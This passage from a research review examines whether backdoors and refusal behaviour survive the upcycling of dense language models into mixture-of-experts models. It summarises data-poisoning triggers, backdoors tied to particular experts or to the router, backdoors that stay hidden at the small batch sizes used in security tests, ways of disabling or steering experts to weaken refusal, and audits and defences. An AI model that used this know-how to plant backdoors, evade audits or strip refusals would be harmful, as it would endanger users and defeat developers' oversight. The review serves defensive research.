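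Hu and colleagues list several limits. They could not test models anywhere near the size of the largest commercial ones. Their planted response was a fixed string, so the results may not apply to a backdoor that writes a different vulnerability for each program. They also did not test midtraining, in which developers continue pretraining on a larger share of high-quality text. This gap is important here because midtraining resembles training after upcycling more closely than fine-tuning does.

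### When clean training removed the backdoor

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the clearest cases of backdoor removal. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. They poisoned some of these pairs by adding the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 90 pairs, or 2%, was enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

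They then trained the models on a harmlessness subset of clean preference data from Anthropic. They trained some models with one pass of DPO and others with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that uses a separate model to score the answers. Both methods brought the ASR close to zero at every model size. In Qwen3-1.7B, clean DPO brought it to 0% even when the researchers had poisoned 4% of the refusals.

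Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean training only deactivates the backdoor, because the backdoor comes back easily if an attacker also poisons the preference data. In Qwen3-1.7B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave an attack success rate of 100%, while poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%. But the preference data in that experiment was poisoned from the start, so the backdoor never went through a clean training stage.

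In another experiment, which is a better test, they put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and a poisoned PPO stage. By then the original backdoor was too weak for the later poison to reactivate it, which looks more like removal or near-removal.

Simple triggers can also disappear in small models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) includes a test of BadNet, a basic attack that pairs a fixed trigger with the desired response. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack success rate was 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and below 5% in LLaMA3.2-1B.

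The planted response seems to matter as much as the trigger. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, which the preference data taught it to handle safely. In the pretraining experiments of Zhang, Rando and colleagues, the attack that most often failed to survive was also a jailbreak, which makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. By contrast, safety training does not specifically target gibberish. One exception to the pattern is the file-path backdoor in the 4B model of Hu and colleagues, which survived training on tens of thousands of ordinary terminal examples.

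For upcycling, this means that ordinary web text may do little to a jailbreak backdoor, but safety training afterwards could still remove it.

### Longer runs of clean pretraining

Fine-tuning is a poor model of upcycling in one respect, because developers who upcycle a model usually continue training it on general text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a closer case in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They resumed pretraining Pythia-6.9B, a dense model, from a checkpoint halfway through its training and mixed in documents that switched from English to German after three Latin words. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they continued on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens at 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step.

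The attack success rate fell slowly. The speed varied with how the researchers had spread the poisoned examples through the training data, but three such runs were too few to identify a rule.

In another experiment, they gave a nearly finished Pythia model five batches of poisoned text, then trained it on clean text until the end of its schedule, about 1,000 steps later. The attack success rate (ASR) fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in steps removed about the same number of percentage points. For example, if the ASR were 90% after 100 steps and 70% after 1,000, the same trend would bring it to about 50% after 10,000 and 30% after 100,000.

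If the decline continued this way, a backdoor could remain detectable after a very long run. But a trend over 1,000 steps, with the learning rate at its lowest, is a weak basis for this forecast. Souly and colleagues think that continued clean training may eventually remove backdoors in some settings. They also report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, although they tested this only with supervised fine-tuning and fairly small models.

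### What changes with upcycling

Training after upcycling can be far longer than in any of these experiments:

| Clean training | Approximate amount | Result for the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by Zhan and colleagues | At most 0.8 billion tokens | ASR of 7% to 20% |
| Fine-tuning by Hu and colleagues | At most 2.9 billion tokens | Up to 49% of responses, depending on size and trigger |
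| Continued pretraining by Souly and colleagues | At least 3.6 billion tokens | Slow decline |
| Largest upcycling run benchmarked by Liew and colleagues | 37 billion tokens | No backdoor |
| The OLMo-1B upcycling test | 610 billion tokens | No backdoor |

The OLMo-1B run used about 170 times as many tokens as the Pythia experiment, which used 3.6 billion. This makes a backdoor much more likely to be lost. The run also used new text throughout, which may remove a backdoor more effectively than repeating a small dataset.

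Each expert sees only part of that text, which favours survival. With *D* tokens, *N* experts and *k* active per token, the average expert trains on

$$D_{\text{expert}} = \frac{k}{N}\,D$$

With eight experts and two active, each expert trains on an average of a quarter of the tokens, or about 152 billion in the OLMo-1B run. An expert that received only 1% of the tokens would still train on about 6 billion, more than the whole Pythia model did in the 1,700-step experiment. To train on fewer, it would have to receive less than about 0.6%, which a load-balancing loss is meant to prevent. Routing therefore reduces the difference in training between the two runs, but for most experts a large difference remains. Routing doesn't reduce the difference for the attention layers, because they train on every token.

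A backdoor is more likely to be lost at higher learning rates. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned at a peak rate of 0.00005, and Hu and colleagues at 0.00004. In their upcycling experiments, Liew and colleagues used peak rates of 0.0004 for their largest model and 0.002 for a small one, so each update could move the weights roughly 10 to 50 times as far.

Weight decay also makes a backdoor more likely to be lost, but it had little or no effect in some of the dense experiments. Hu and colleagues set it to zero for both fine-tuning and DPO, whereas pretraining runs, including their own, commonly use a coefficient of 0.1. Rarely used experts are especially vulnerable to weight decay because they get fewer gradient updates to rebuild their weights.

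A newly initialised router also makes the backdoor more likely to be lost, mainly in recipes whose gate weights add up to much less than one at the start. None of the dense models went through a comparable disturbance. Part of the drop in attack success rate that it causes could be temporary.

The content of general web pages probably makes a backdoor more likely to survive, because they rarely look like a triggered prompt, whereas the clean sessions that Zhan and colleagues used looked almost exactly like one.

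A backdoor seems most likely to survive a short upcycling run of a few billion tokens in a weakened but measurable form. It is much more likely to be lost after hundreds of billions of tokens, particularly if an attacker added it with a small amount of fine-tuning. A backdoor that a large parent learned throughout its own pretraining would be more likely to survive. Both estimates are extrapolations, and the one for long runs goes more than a hundredfold beyond the Pythia experiment.

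A dense model has only one copy of each layer, so these studies can't directly show whether a backdoor would become confined to some experts. The closest parallel is the pair of 7B models that Zhan and colleagues trained on different data from the same backdoored checkpoint, which ended with ASRs of 16% and 2%. Experts also start as identical copies and train on different tokens, so their backdoors could diverge too, though probably by less. The two models differed in all their layers and in the length of their training, whereas experts in the same layer train for the same number of steps and share the rest of the network.

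## Where refusal and similar behaviours sit in finished mixture-of-experts models

Researchers can also take a finished MoE model, interfere with some of its experts, and see how a behaviour changes. They have mostly done this with refusal of harmful requests. The results help show whether a disposition can depend on a few experts, but not how that dependence arose.

### Switching off a few experts

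Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, 128 in each of its 48 layers. *SAFEX* (2025) reports that disabling 12 of them reduced the share of harmful requests the model refused from 93.6% to 71.6%. This is a fall of 22 percentage points, or 23.5% in relative terms, although the paper calls it a 22% drop.

The researchers chose experts that were consistently busy on plain harmful requests but not on versions reworded to get around the model's safeguards. They repeated the comparison on several samples of prompts and kept only the experts that stood out every time. They then did the same with three other models:

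| Model | Experts disabled | Share of routed experts | Refusal before | Refusal after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 0.20% | 93.6% | 71.6% | 22.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 5 | 0.35% | 87.4% | 65.0% | 22.4 |
| deepseek-moe-16b-chat | 5 | 0.29% | 85.2% | 64.4% | 20.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 2 | 0.78% | 70.8% | 51.2% | 19.6 |

These are large effects for so few experts, but every model kept about three-quarters of its refusals, so none depended entirely on the disabled experts to refuse.

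*SAFEX*'s main weakness is that it lacks a control that disables random experts. The chosen experts were among the most active on harmful prompts, so disabling them would disrupt much of the model's computation whatever their function. The best control would be to disable equally active experts with no apparent link to refusal. The paper also doesn't report scores on ordinary tasks after the experts were disabled, so general damage to the model could explain some of the lost refusals.

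The closest comparison to a control is a set of 15 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the researchers apparently chose without the repeated sampling. Disabling them lowered refusal by only 7 points, to 86.6%. This suggests that the choice of experts matters, although these 15 were not chosen at random either.

The researchers also argue that dependence on a few experts makes MoE models easier to jailbreak. Reworded requests lowered refusal by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 points in the dense Qwen3-32B. But the dense model uses about ten times as many parameters for each token, which could explain the difference just as well.

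### How much of the refusal signal experts carry

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, left the experts switched on. They used a known property of chat models: the internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts differ, on average, in a particular direction, and removing that direction makes a model refuse less. They wanted to know how much of this signal comes from the experts. Leaving out normalisation, the output of an MoE block is

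$$\text{output} = x + a + \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(x + a)$$

where *x* is the vector that enters the block, *a* is what attention adds, and the last term is the experts' contribution. A direction calculated from the whole output includes all three parts, whereas a direction calculated from an expert includes only what that expert puts out.

Researchers tested three models on 100 harmful instructions, each with no system prompt, a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a longer safety prompt. Intervening on a whole layer made the models comply with 66% to 94% of the requests. On average, intervening on one expert in the same layer achieved 54% of that compliance rate, and intervening on all the experts in that layer achieved 61%. When the researchers could choose a different layer, both expert-level methods reached 78%.

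These averages hide large differences between models. They also don't subtract the requests that the models would have complied with anyway. The table gives compliance rates instead, worked out from the reported percentages and averaged over the three system prompts:

| Model | No intervention | Whole layer | One expert, same layer | All experts, same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3% | 81% | 38% | 57% |
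| Mixtral | 20% | 82% | 18% | 31% |
| OLMoE | 50% | 92% | 90% | 72% |

In OLMoE, intervening on one expert produced nearly the whole effect. In Mixtral, intervening on one expert in that layer had no effect, as the resulting rate of 18% was slightly below the rate with no intervention. Subtracting the no-intervention rate in every setting lowers the average recovery from 54% to about 45%.

The experts mattered less when the model had a system prompt. With no system prompt, the two methods that acted on experts in the same layer recovered 76% of the whole-layer effect, but with safety prompts they recovered less than half. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layers store refusal learned in training, while attention brings in instructions from the prompt, but they did not isolate the attention layers to test this.

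They also checked whether routing statistics can be used to identify the experts that matter for refusal. For each expert, they compared how often it was the router's first choice on harmful and on harmless prompts. The difference had little correlation with how well the expert's direction suppressed refusal. Experts picked by routing did better than random ones only in GPT-OSS. In Mixtral with a safety prompt, the random ones did better on average.

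Counting only the router's first-choice expert can also make routing look more specialised than it is. In GPT-OSS, the first of the four chosen experts had only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Marbut and colleagues conclude that refusal depends unevenly on many components and has no single mechanism. Someone looking for an inherited disposition could therefore easily pick the wrong experts by relying on routing records alone.

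### Behaviours other than refusal

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, studied whether a model answers from a supplied document or from memory. They gave models the same questions with and without a supporting document and noted which experts the routers used more often in each case. They then adjusted the routing to favour the experts linked with using the document and avoid those linked with memory, without changing any weights.

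Changing the routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised accuracy from 28% to 45% on a test where the model has to point out that documents contradict each other. Accuracy also rose from 81% to 97% on a test where the model should accept deliberately false statements for the sake of the question. It stayed at 95% on an ordinary reading test, so the change did not simply make the model better or worse at everything.

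With the same approach, favouring experts linked with refusals raised the share of safe responses by up to 20 percentage points across the models, and favouring those linked with harmful answers lowered it by up to 41.

One result suggests that several mechanisms maintain refusal. On 50 harmful prompts, GPT-OSS-120B still gave safe responses 90% of the time when researchers changed only its routing, and 100% of the time when they used only an existing jailbreak prompt. When they combined the two, none of the responses were safe. A model can therefore lose one of these mechanisms with little visible effect, then stop refusing entirely when it loses another.

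The experts linked most strongly with safety and with the use of documents were mainly in the middle layers. However, Fayyaz and colleagues identified the safety experts by comparing refusals with harmful answers to the same prompts, so an expert that often processes apologies would look like a safety expert even if the decision to refuse came from somewhere else. *THESIS-MoE* (2026), which is about models that change their answers to agree with the user, cites earlier evidence that routing in safety-trained models follows topic more than behaviour. If so, the same experts could process two prompts very differently.

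### An expert can be needed without containing the behaviour

*SAFEX* and the steering study measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about how concentrated refusal is. Disabling an expert tests whether the model depends on it, not whether the expert contains the behaviour. An expert contains a behaviour if its own weights can produce that behaviour, or its layer's part of it, given the right input.

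A behaviour can depend on an expert that doesn't contain it. For example, an expert in an early layer might detect the names of poisons, and later layers might use this information to determine whether the model refuses. Disabling the early expert would then stop the model from refusing requests about poisons, even though the later layers are unchanged.

An expert can also contain a behaviour without being needed for it. Right after plain copying, for example, every expert contains the behaviour, so a study like *SAFEX* would find no critical experts.

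Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, ran both kinds of test on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They found the experts that tokens about religion used most often and forced other text through those experts in 16 middle layers. Religious words became about seven times as likely as when the text was forced through random experts, but the text the model then wrote hardly changed. When they instead removed one of these experts from a layer where the router had chosen it, the probability of religious words fell by only 0.26 percentage points more than when they removed a comparable expert, and that difference was not statistically reliable.

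The experts therefore seem to make the model more likely to produce religious words, but the model may be able to compensate when one is missing. The two tests differed in strength, however, because one changed 16 layers and the other changed one, and because forcing gave the chosen experts more weight than they would normally get. When Athmaram and colleagues set the weight close to what a router's first choice normally receives, religious words were still about 3.5 times as likely as in the unmodified model, but the effect disappeared when they set it to an equal share among eight experts.

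A rough calculation shows how 12 experts can have a large effect without containing most of the refusal behaviour. Disabling the 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered the logit of the refusal rate, the measure used in the earlier invented example, from 2.68 to 0.92, a change of 1.76. If the model would refuse 5% of harmful requests with no refusal mechanism at all, the whole mechanism adds 5.63 to the logit. The 12 experts, which are 0.2% of the total, would then account for a little under a third of the mechanism's effect, and the rest would come from other parts of the model. The 5% is an assumption, and the calculation ignores differences between prompts.

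The steering study doesn't measure what an expert contains either, because an expert's output can include a refusal signal passed on from earlier layers. A second test in *SAFEX* has the same problem. Simple classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless prompts more accurately using the outputs of selected experts than using those of random experts nearby, but the vector that enters an expert may already contain that information.

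Mixtral is the only model in both sets of results on refusal. Disabling two experts lowered its refusal rate by 19.6 points. Steering with one expert had no effect in the layer where the whole-layer method worked best, but steering with an expert from another layer worked under two of the three system prompts. These results may mean that a few experts in particular layers have a large influence, while much of the signal also travels through attention and the vectors that bypass the experts.

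### Putting refusal in the shared experts

If refusal depends on which experts the router picks, a change in routing can weaken it. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by training only the shared experts, which process every token. They added a small low-rank change to each shared expert's matrices and trained it with direct preference optimisation on 41,251 pairs of safer and less safe answers. They froze everything else, including the router and the routed experts. The trainable part was at most 0.25% of each model.

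The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with, before and after this training. For the third column, the researchers also disabled safety-linked neurons in the routed experts. General ability is the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths.

| Model | Harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts | Harmful requests, routed experts impaired | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
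| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 27.5% to 15.6% | 66.4% to 57.5% | 39.4% to 14.8% | 49.9 to 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% to 8.5% | 70.1% to 46.8% | 74.2% to 13.8% | 43.9 to 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% to 2.4% | 53.6% to 33.8% | 48.0% to 25.5% | 61.5 to 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% to 1.1% | 31.9% to 24.0% | 5.9% to 13.2% | 69.6 to 69.2 |

Safety training in shared experts can reduce the dependence on routing, but does not always remove it. The training worked well on plain harmful requests, and in three of the four models it still helped when the routed experts were impaired. In the fourth, Qwen3.5, the trained version complied more often than the original when the routed experts were impaired. Qwen3.5's shared expert is only 512 neurons wide, compared with 5,632 in Qwen1.5-MoE. Meng and colleagues suggest that most of Qwen3.5's safety behaviour is in the routed experts and that the training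 may have disrupted them.

The protection was also limited against fine-tuning. After training on 300 harmful examples, the protected models complied with 47% to 87% of requests, compared with 53% to 94% for the originals.

Meng and colleagues compared training the shared and routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, using a variant of SEAL that also discourages changes to neurons already linked with safety. Training the shared experts lowered compliance with harmful requests from 27.5% to 13.1%. Training a similar number of parameters in the routed experts lowered it only to 22.2%, and training four to five times as many lowered it to 18.8%. Training both kinds of expert together lowered it to 8.2%.

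They report that the routed experts received weaker gradients during this training, which fits the earlier result from Coder-MoE's shared expert.

*SEAL* reports in its abstract that combining its method with router-level defences lowers the compliance rate to 4.8%. But the matching result in the body of the paper comes from training shared and routed experts together in Qwen1.5-MoE, and *SEAL* leaves combinations with router defences to future work in its discussion section.

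*SEAL* mainly shows where developers can put refusal, but the original models provide some evidence about where it was before. In DeepSeekMoE-16B, disabling safety-linked neurons in the shared experts barely changed compliance (61.3% to 60.3%), while disabling them in the routed experts raised it to 74.2%. In GLM, compliance fell from 20.7% to 14.3% when the neurons were disabled in the shared experts and rose to 48.0% when they were disabled in the routed experts. Refusal in these models thus seems to have depended more on the routed experts, although the routed experts also have far more neurons to disable.

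### What this says about inheritance

If upcycling tends to leave the same behaviour in every expert, upcycled models should depend less on any particular few than models trained from scratch. The available results are not enough to test this properly. None of these studies sorts its models by origin, but the developers of four of the models have said how they began. Qwen upcycled one of them, while the Allen Institute for AI and DeepSeek trained the other three from scratch:

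| Origin | Model | Studies that tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Upcycled | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | *SAFEX*, Meng and colleagues, Athmaram and colleagues |
| From scratch | OLMoE | Marbut and colleagues, Fayyaz and colleagues, Athmaram and colleagues |
| From scratch | DeepSeekMoE-16B | *SAFEX*, Meng and colleagues |
| From scratch | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Athmaram and colleagues |
| Reportedly upcycled, unconfirmed | Mixtral | *SAFEX*, Marbut and colleagues, Fayyaz and colleagues |
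| Treated as unknown | Qwen3, Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS, GLM and Phi models | At least one of the five studies |

The closest comparison is between two of the models in *SAFEX*. Disabling five experts lowered refusal by 22.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, which is upcycled, and by 20.8 points in the chat version of DeepSeekMoE-16B, which is not. The upcycled model therefore depended on a few experts at least as much as the other. But the comparison covers only one model of each kind, their developers trained them on different data, and five experts are a slightly larger share of the routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE.

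Athmaram and colleagues tested Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite for topics rather than refusal. They checked whether each of six concepts had its own sequence of most-used experts. All six did in OLMoE and five did in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but only three did in Qwen1.5-MoE, where several concepts shared one sequence. Qwen1.5-MoE is the only upcycled model of the three, so this is what we would expect if upcycled experts specialise less. However, the researchers think the reason may be the number of routed experts used per token, which is eight in OLMoE, six in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and four in Qwen1.5-MoE. With only one upcycled model, we can't tell which explanation is right.

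The timing of safety training is a bigger problem than the number of models. Developers usually upcycle a base model, train it on general text, and only then teach it to refuse harmful requests. By that point the experts already differ, and the router may already send harmful topics to some of them more than others. If so, safety training would mostly update those experts, and refusal could become concentrated in them even if the dense parent never had it.

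An inherited behaviour, by contrast, starts in every copied expert, so it becomes concentrated only if further training removes it from some experts and leaves it in others. The concentration of refusal in finished models shows that a behaviour can depend heavily on a few experts, and UpSafe showed that developers can produce such differences between experts on purpose. Neither result shows that an inherited behaviour becomes confined to a few experts without deliberate effort.

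Refusal could still be used to study inheritance if the dense parent already had it. A researcher could build a model whose experts are exact copies of a dense chat model's feed-forward layers, then train it on text that contains no refusals. At regular intervals during training, they could disable individual experts and test whether the model still refuses, disabling other, equally busy experts as a control. At the start, disabling any one expert should have no effect. If refusal gradually came to depend on a few experts, the researcher could route harmful requests to the others to see whether they had lost the behaviour or still had it but rarely received such requests.

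## Whether routing can hide a backdoor

The router could in effect hide a backdoor if an expert has a behaviour but rarely receives the prompts that call for it. How well the backdoor stays hidden would depend on whether someone tests the model's answers, records which experts the router uses, or inspects and removes individual experts.

### Backdoors planted in finished models

The most detailed evidence comes from attacks on finished MoE models. In *BADMOE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE-16B. They tied each backdoor to two experts in the same layer, choosing experts that the model used relatively little for the target task. None of these backdoors came from a dense parent, so the results show what is possible in an MoE model but are not direct evidence about inheritance.

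In the classification tasks, the planted response was a fixed label. In the other two tasks, the model insulted the user or refused a harmless request. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeekMoE-16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short film reviews | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Sentiment of long film reviews | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
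| News topics | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Emotion in tweets | 61.6% | 76.3% | 92.6% |
| Insulting the user (sentiment steering) | 97.8% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

Performance without the trigger hardly changed. Accuracy on the classification tasks was at most 0.7 points below that of models fine-tuned the same way on clean data.

The backdoor also worked when Wang and colleagues trained all the experts in the layer instead of only two. The attack success rate for sentiment steering was then 96.3% on Mixtral, compared with 97.8% for two experts, and 99.8% on OLMoE, compared with 99.5%. These differences are too small to favour either approach.

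The experts that the model used most for the task could also carry a backdoor. With these experts, the attack success rate for sentiment steering was 84.5% on Mixtral and 94.7% on OLMoE. For news topics, it was 100% on Mixtral and 97.2% on OLMoE.

An earlier attack, BadSwitch, relied more directly on routing. In *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on Switch Transformer, DeepSeekMoE-16B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. They reported attack success rates of 90% to 100% on classification and 53% to 100% on text generation. Qwen1.5-MoE is an upcycled model, but here too the researchers inserted the backdoor into the finished model.

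BadSwitch uses a rule that restricts triggered inputs to a chosen group of experts, so the software running the model has to recognise the trigger and override the router. When Wang and colleagues tested an adapted version without this rule, its attack success rate was between 0% and 16%. On DeepSeekMoE-16B, the rate for short film reviews was 9.3%, whereas Zhao and colleagues had reported 100%.

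The rule may not be the whole explanation. In one test on Switch Transformer, Zhao and colleagues let triggered inputs use all eight experts, which amounts to ordinary routing. The ASR was still 87.0%, compared with 90.4% for a group of three experts. However, results for other group sizes varied erratically, and the two teams' versions of the attack differed in other ways.

The distinction matters for upcycling because a developer normally downloads a dense parent's weights and runs the new model with their own software. A backdoor that needs a special routing rule would not work unless someone also tampered with that software.

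### Tests that never contain the trigger

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor in an MoE model, as in a dense one, because the test prompts don't contain the trigger. This is true whichever experts carry the backdoor. Wang and colleagues ran their sentiment-steering models on 2,464 prompts without the trigger, including computer code, long documents and text in 15 languages. The Mixtral and OLMoE versions never produced the planted insult, and the DeepSeek version produced it once.

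This kind of hiding doesn't need routing at all. A backdoor copied into every expert would be just as silent on ordinary prompts.

However, the limits some MoE models place on the number of tokens per expert can make a backdoor hard to find even with the trigger. In *Capacity Overflow*, Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built such a backdoor for image models. Its ASR was below 9% in the small batches typical of security tests and 76% to 87% in large ones. A dense parent has no such limits, so it could not pass on a ready-made backdoor of this kind. But the result is a good reason to test an upcycled model with the batch sizes and token limits it will use in deployment, as well as with the limits switched off.

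### What routing statistics reveal

Wang and colleagues compared 500 prompts with and without the trigger and recorded how the routing changed in the attacked layer. The average probability that the router gave to the two affected experts rose by only 0.29 to 0.51 percentage points. Other measurements changed more:

| Model | Average probability of the two experts | How often the router chose the more affected expert | The two experts' share of the routed output |
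|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 24.3% to 24.8% | 19.6% to 22.8% | 24.4% to 27.1% |
| OLMoE | 1.9% to 2.2% | 1.9% to 7.8% | 0.5% to 4.2% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 2.5% to 2.9% | 3.0% to 7.6% | 0.8% to 3.3% |

The rise in probability is small partly because the average covers every token in the prompt, while the trigger is only two tokens long. For example, if a prompt has 50 tokens and the probability rises by 10 percentage points on the two trigger tokens alone, the average rises by 0.4 points.

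Not all of the affected experts were little-used. Without the trigger, the affected pair in Mixtral got 24.3% of the probability, close to the 25% that two of its eight experts would get if the router treated all of them equally. The two affected experts in OLMoE were much closer to idle, processing 1.9% and 0.3% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for an average expert in that model.

With the trigger, OLMoE's router chose one expert about four times as often, so a defender who compared the same prompts with and without it could probably notice the change. But a defender who already knows the trigger can check the model's answers instead. One who doesn't know it would have to spot something odd in overall expert usage. Even when Wang and colleagues used 800 film-review prompts that all contained the trigger, the affected experts were used less than the median expert.

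They also tested a stronger audit, in which the defender has a trusted earlier version of the model. The audit measured how far a backdoored Mixtral had drifted from the trusted version, and compared that with the drift of versions fine-tuned on clean data. They scored each measurement by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

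| Measurement | AUROC | Backdoored cases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the router's probabilities | 0.427 | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Change in how often it chose each expert | 0.494 | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Change in the size of expert outputs | 0.883 | 55.0% | 1.0% |
| All three combined | 0.729 | 13.0% | 8.5% |

Both routing measurements were useless, which isn't surprising because the attack left the router's weights unchanged. The size of the experts' outputs was much more informative, but it still missed almost half the cases.

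The audit also identified which two experts had changed, but not whether the change was malicious, because clean fine-tuning had changed the same experts by about as much. Identifying changed experts would be less helpful in an upcycled model, since further training changes every expert.

Routing records can still contain information about training. According to *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), patterns of expert use form a lasting fingerprint of the fine-tuning data, and outsiders can recover this fingerprint through ordinary interactions with the model. But a backdoor is a much smaller target than a whole dataset. Wang and colleagues poisoned only 1% of their examples, and further training after upcycling normally uses clean text.

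### Replacing, removing and bypassing experts

The most effective defence Wang and colleagues tested was to replace the two affected experts with clean copies from the original model. Before replacement, the three models gave the planted response on 196, 198 and 199 of 200 triggered prompts. Afterwards, none of them gave it. Replacing the same number of other experts had no effect.

This is strong evidence that the backdoor depended on those two experts. The attack had also changed the attention layers, and those changes stayed in place, so they could not produce the response alone.

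In a related test, Wang and colleagues forced ordinary prompts through the affected experts. The planted response never appeared, so producing it required the trigger as well as the route. Likewise, the forced-routing test for upcycled models can reveal a backdoor only if the prompts contain the trigger.

Replacement requires knowing which experts to replace and having clean weights for them. Wang and colleagues therefore tried two defences that require neither. Pruning permanently removed little-used experts from every layer. Rerouting kept the experts' weights but blocked the two least-used of Mixtral's eight experts in each layer, or the eight least-used of OLMoE's 64, and sent their tokens to other experts. In the table, ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

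| Model and defence | ASR | Helpfulness (1 to 10) | Chat summaries (ROUGE-1) | Product classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, no defence | 100% | 5.89 | 38.2 | 74.8% |
| Mixtral, pruning | 0% | 3.27 | 29.8 | 46.3% |
| Mixtral, rerouting | 18% | 5.30 | 36.0 | 56.3% |
| OLMoE, no defence | 100% | 5.43 | 31.6 | 52.0% |
| OLMoE, pruning | 0% | 2.93 | 5.9 | 24.0% |
| OLMoE, rerouting | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.1 | 47.0% |

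Pruning removed the backdoor but seriously damaged both models, partly because the cut-offs were so high. It removed every expert that processed less than the average share of tokens (25% in Mixtral and 12.5% in OLMoE), which was probably around half of the experts or more. A lower cut-off might have done less damage, but could also have left the backdoor in place.

Rerouting was a better compromise, especially in OLMoE, where the ASR fell to 0.5%. It still lowered performance on every task.

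Both defences depend on the text used to measure how often each expert is used. In a separate OLMoE test, the two affected experts ranked 55th and 35th out of 64 by usage on general instructions, but first and second on chat summaries. A defender who measured usage on chat summaries would have kept both.

Defences designed for dense models worked poorly. On Mixtral, methods such as filtering out odd words, fine-tuning on clean data and pruning without regard to experts left the attack success rate (ASR) between 81.5% and 99%. After fine-tuning for three passes over 4,000 clean instruction examples, the ASR was still 92.5%.

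Wang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor survived clean fine-tuning because little-used experts receive fewer updates. If so, an inherited backdoor might also last longer in such experts. But their comparison doesn't isolate this cause. They say several simpler backdoors in the study used the same experts, and clean fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate of three of these to between 76% and 90%. These backdoors differed from the first mainly in their triggers, so the trigger may have mattered as much as the location.

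Results from image models also suggest that pruning may not be enough to remove a backdoor. In *BadPatches*, te Lintelo, Chan and Picek (2025) reached an attack success rate of 83.2% after poisoning 0.01% of the training data, and found that removing the backdoor required fine-tuning as well as pruning.

Replacing the experts with clean copies would not remove a backdoor that depended on the router. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* produced such a backdoor in OLMoE by freezing all the experts and training only the router on poisoned data. Switching off one trigger-linked expert in each layer lowered the rate of the planted behaviour from about 99.8% to 23%, while switching off comparable experts made little difference. Since the experts had never changed, a defender would have to restore the router.

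A dense parent has no router, so an inherited backdoor can't originate in the routing. Poisoned training after upcycling could still add a backdoor to the router once the experts differ enough for the choice between them to matter.

### Backdoors inherited from a dense parent

Wang and colleagues give a simple limit on how much a few affected experts can change a layer's output directly. It depends on *G(x)*, the total gate weight of the affected experts, which also appeared in the calculation for Kim and colleagues' mixtures of safe and harmful parents. The change Δ*y* in the layer's output satisfies

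$$\|\Delta y(x)\| \le \Gamma(x)\,G(x)$$

where Γ(*x*) is an upper limit on the change in any one affected expert's output. If the affected experts have only 5% of the gate weight, the change in the layer's output can be at most 5% of that limit.

If a backdoor is tied to a few experts, *G* can therefore be small on ordinary tokens and larger when the trigger is present. Right after plain copying, *G* is 1 for every token if the gate weights add up to one, so routing cannot hide a backdoor at this stage.

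Routing could hide the backdoor only if further training erased it from often-used experts and left it in rarely used ones. No study found so far shows this. Rarely used experts get less training on clean text, but load balancing limits the difference, and the OLMoE test shows that an expert rarely used on one kind of text may be used heavily on another. Training on a broad mixture of text would tend to even out these differences.

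A rough calculation suggests that unequal use of experts would only partly confine a backdoor to the less-used ones. In the earlier example based on Souly and colleagues' results, each tenfold increase in clean training lowered the ASR by 20 percentage points. If individual experts followed the same trend, an expert with a tenth as much clean training as another would have an ASR 20 points higher, and one with a third as much would have an ASR about 10 points higher. These are only rough estimates, because the trend comes from whole dense models over fairly short runs.

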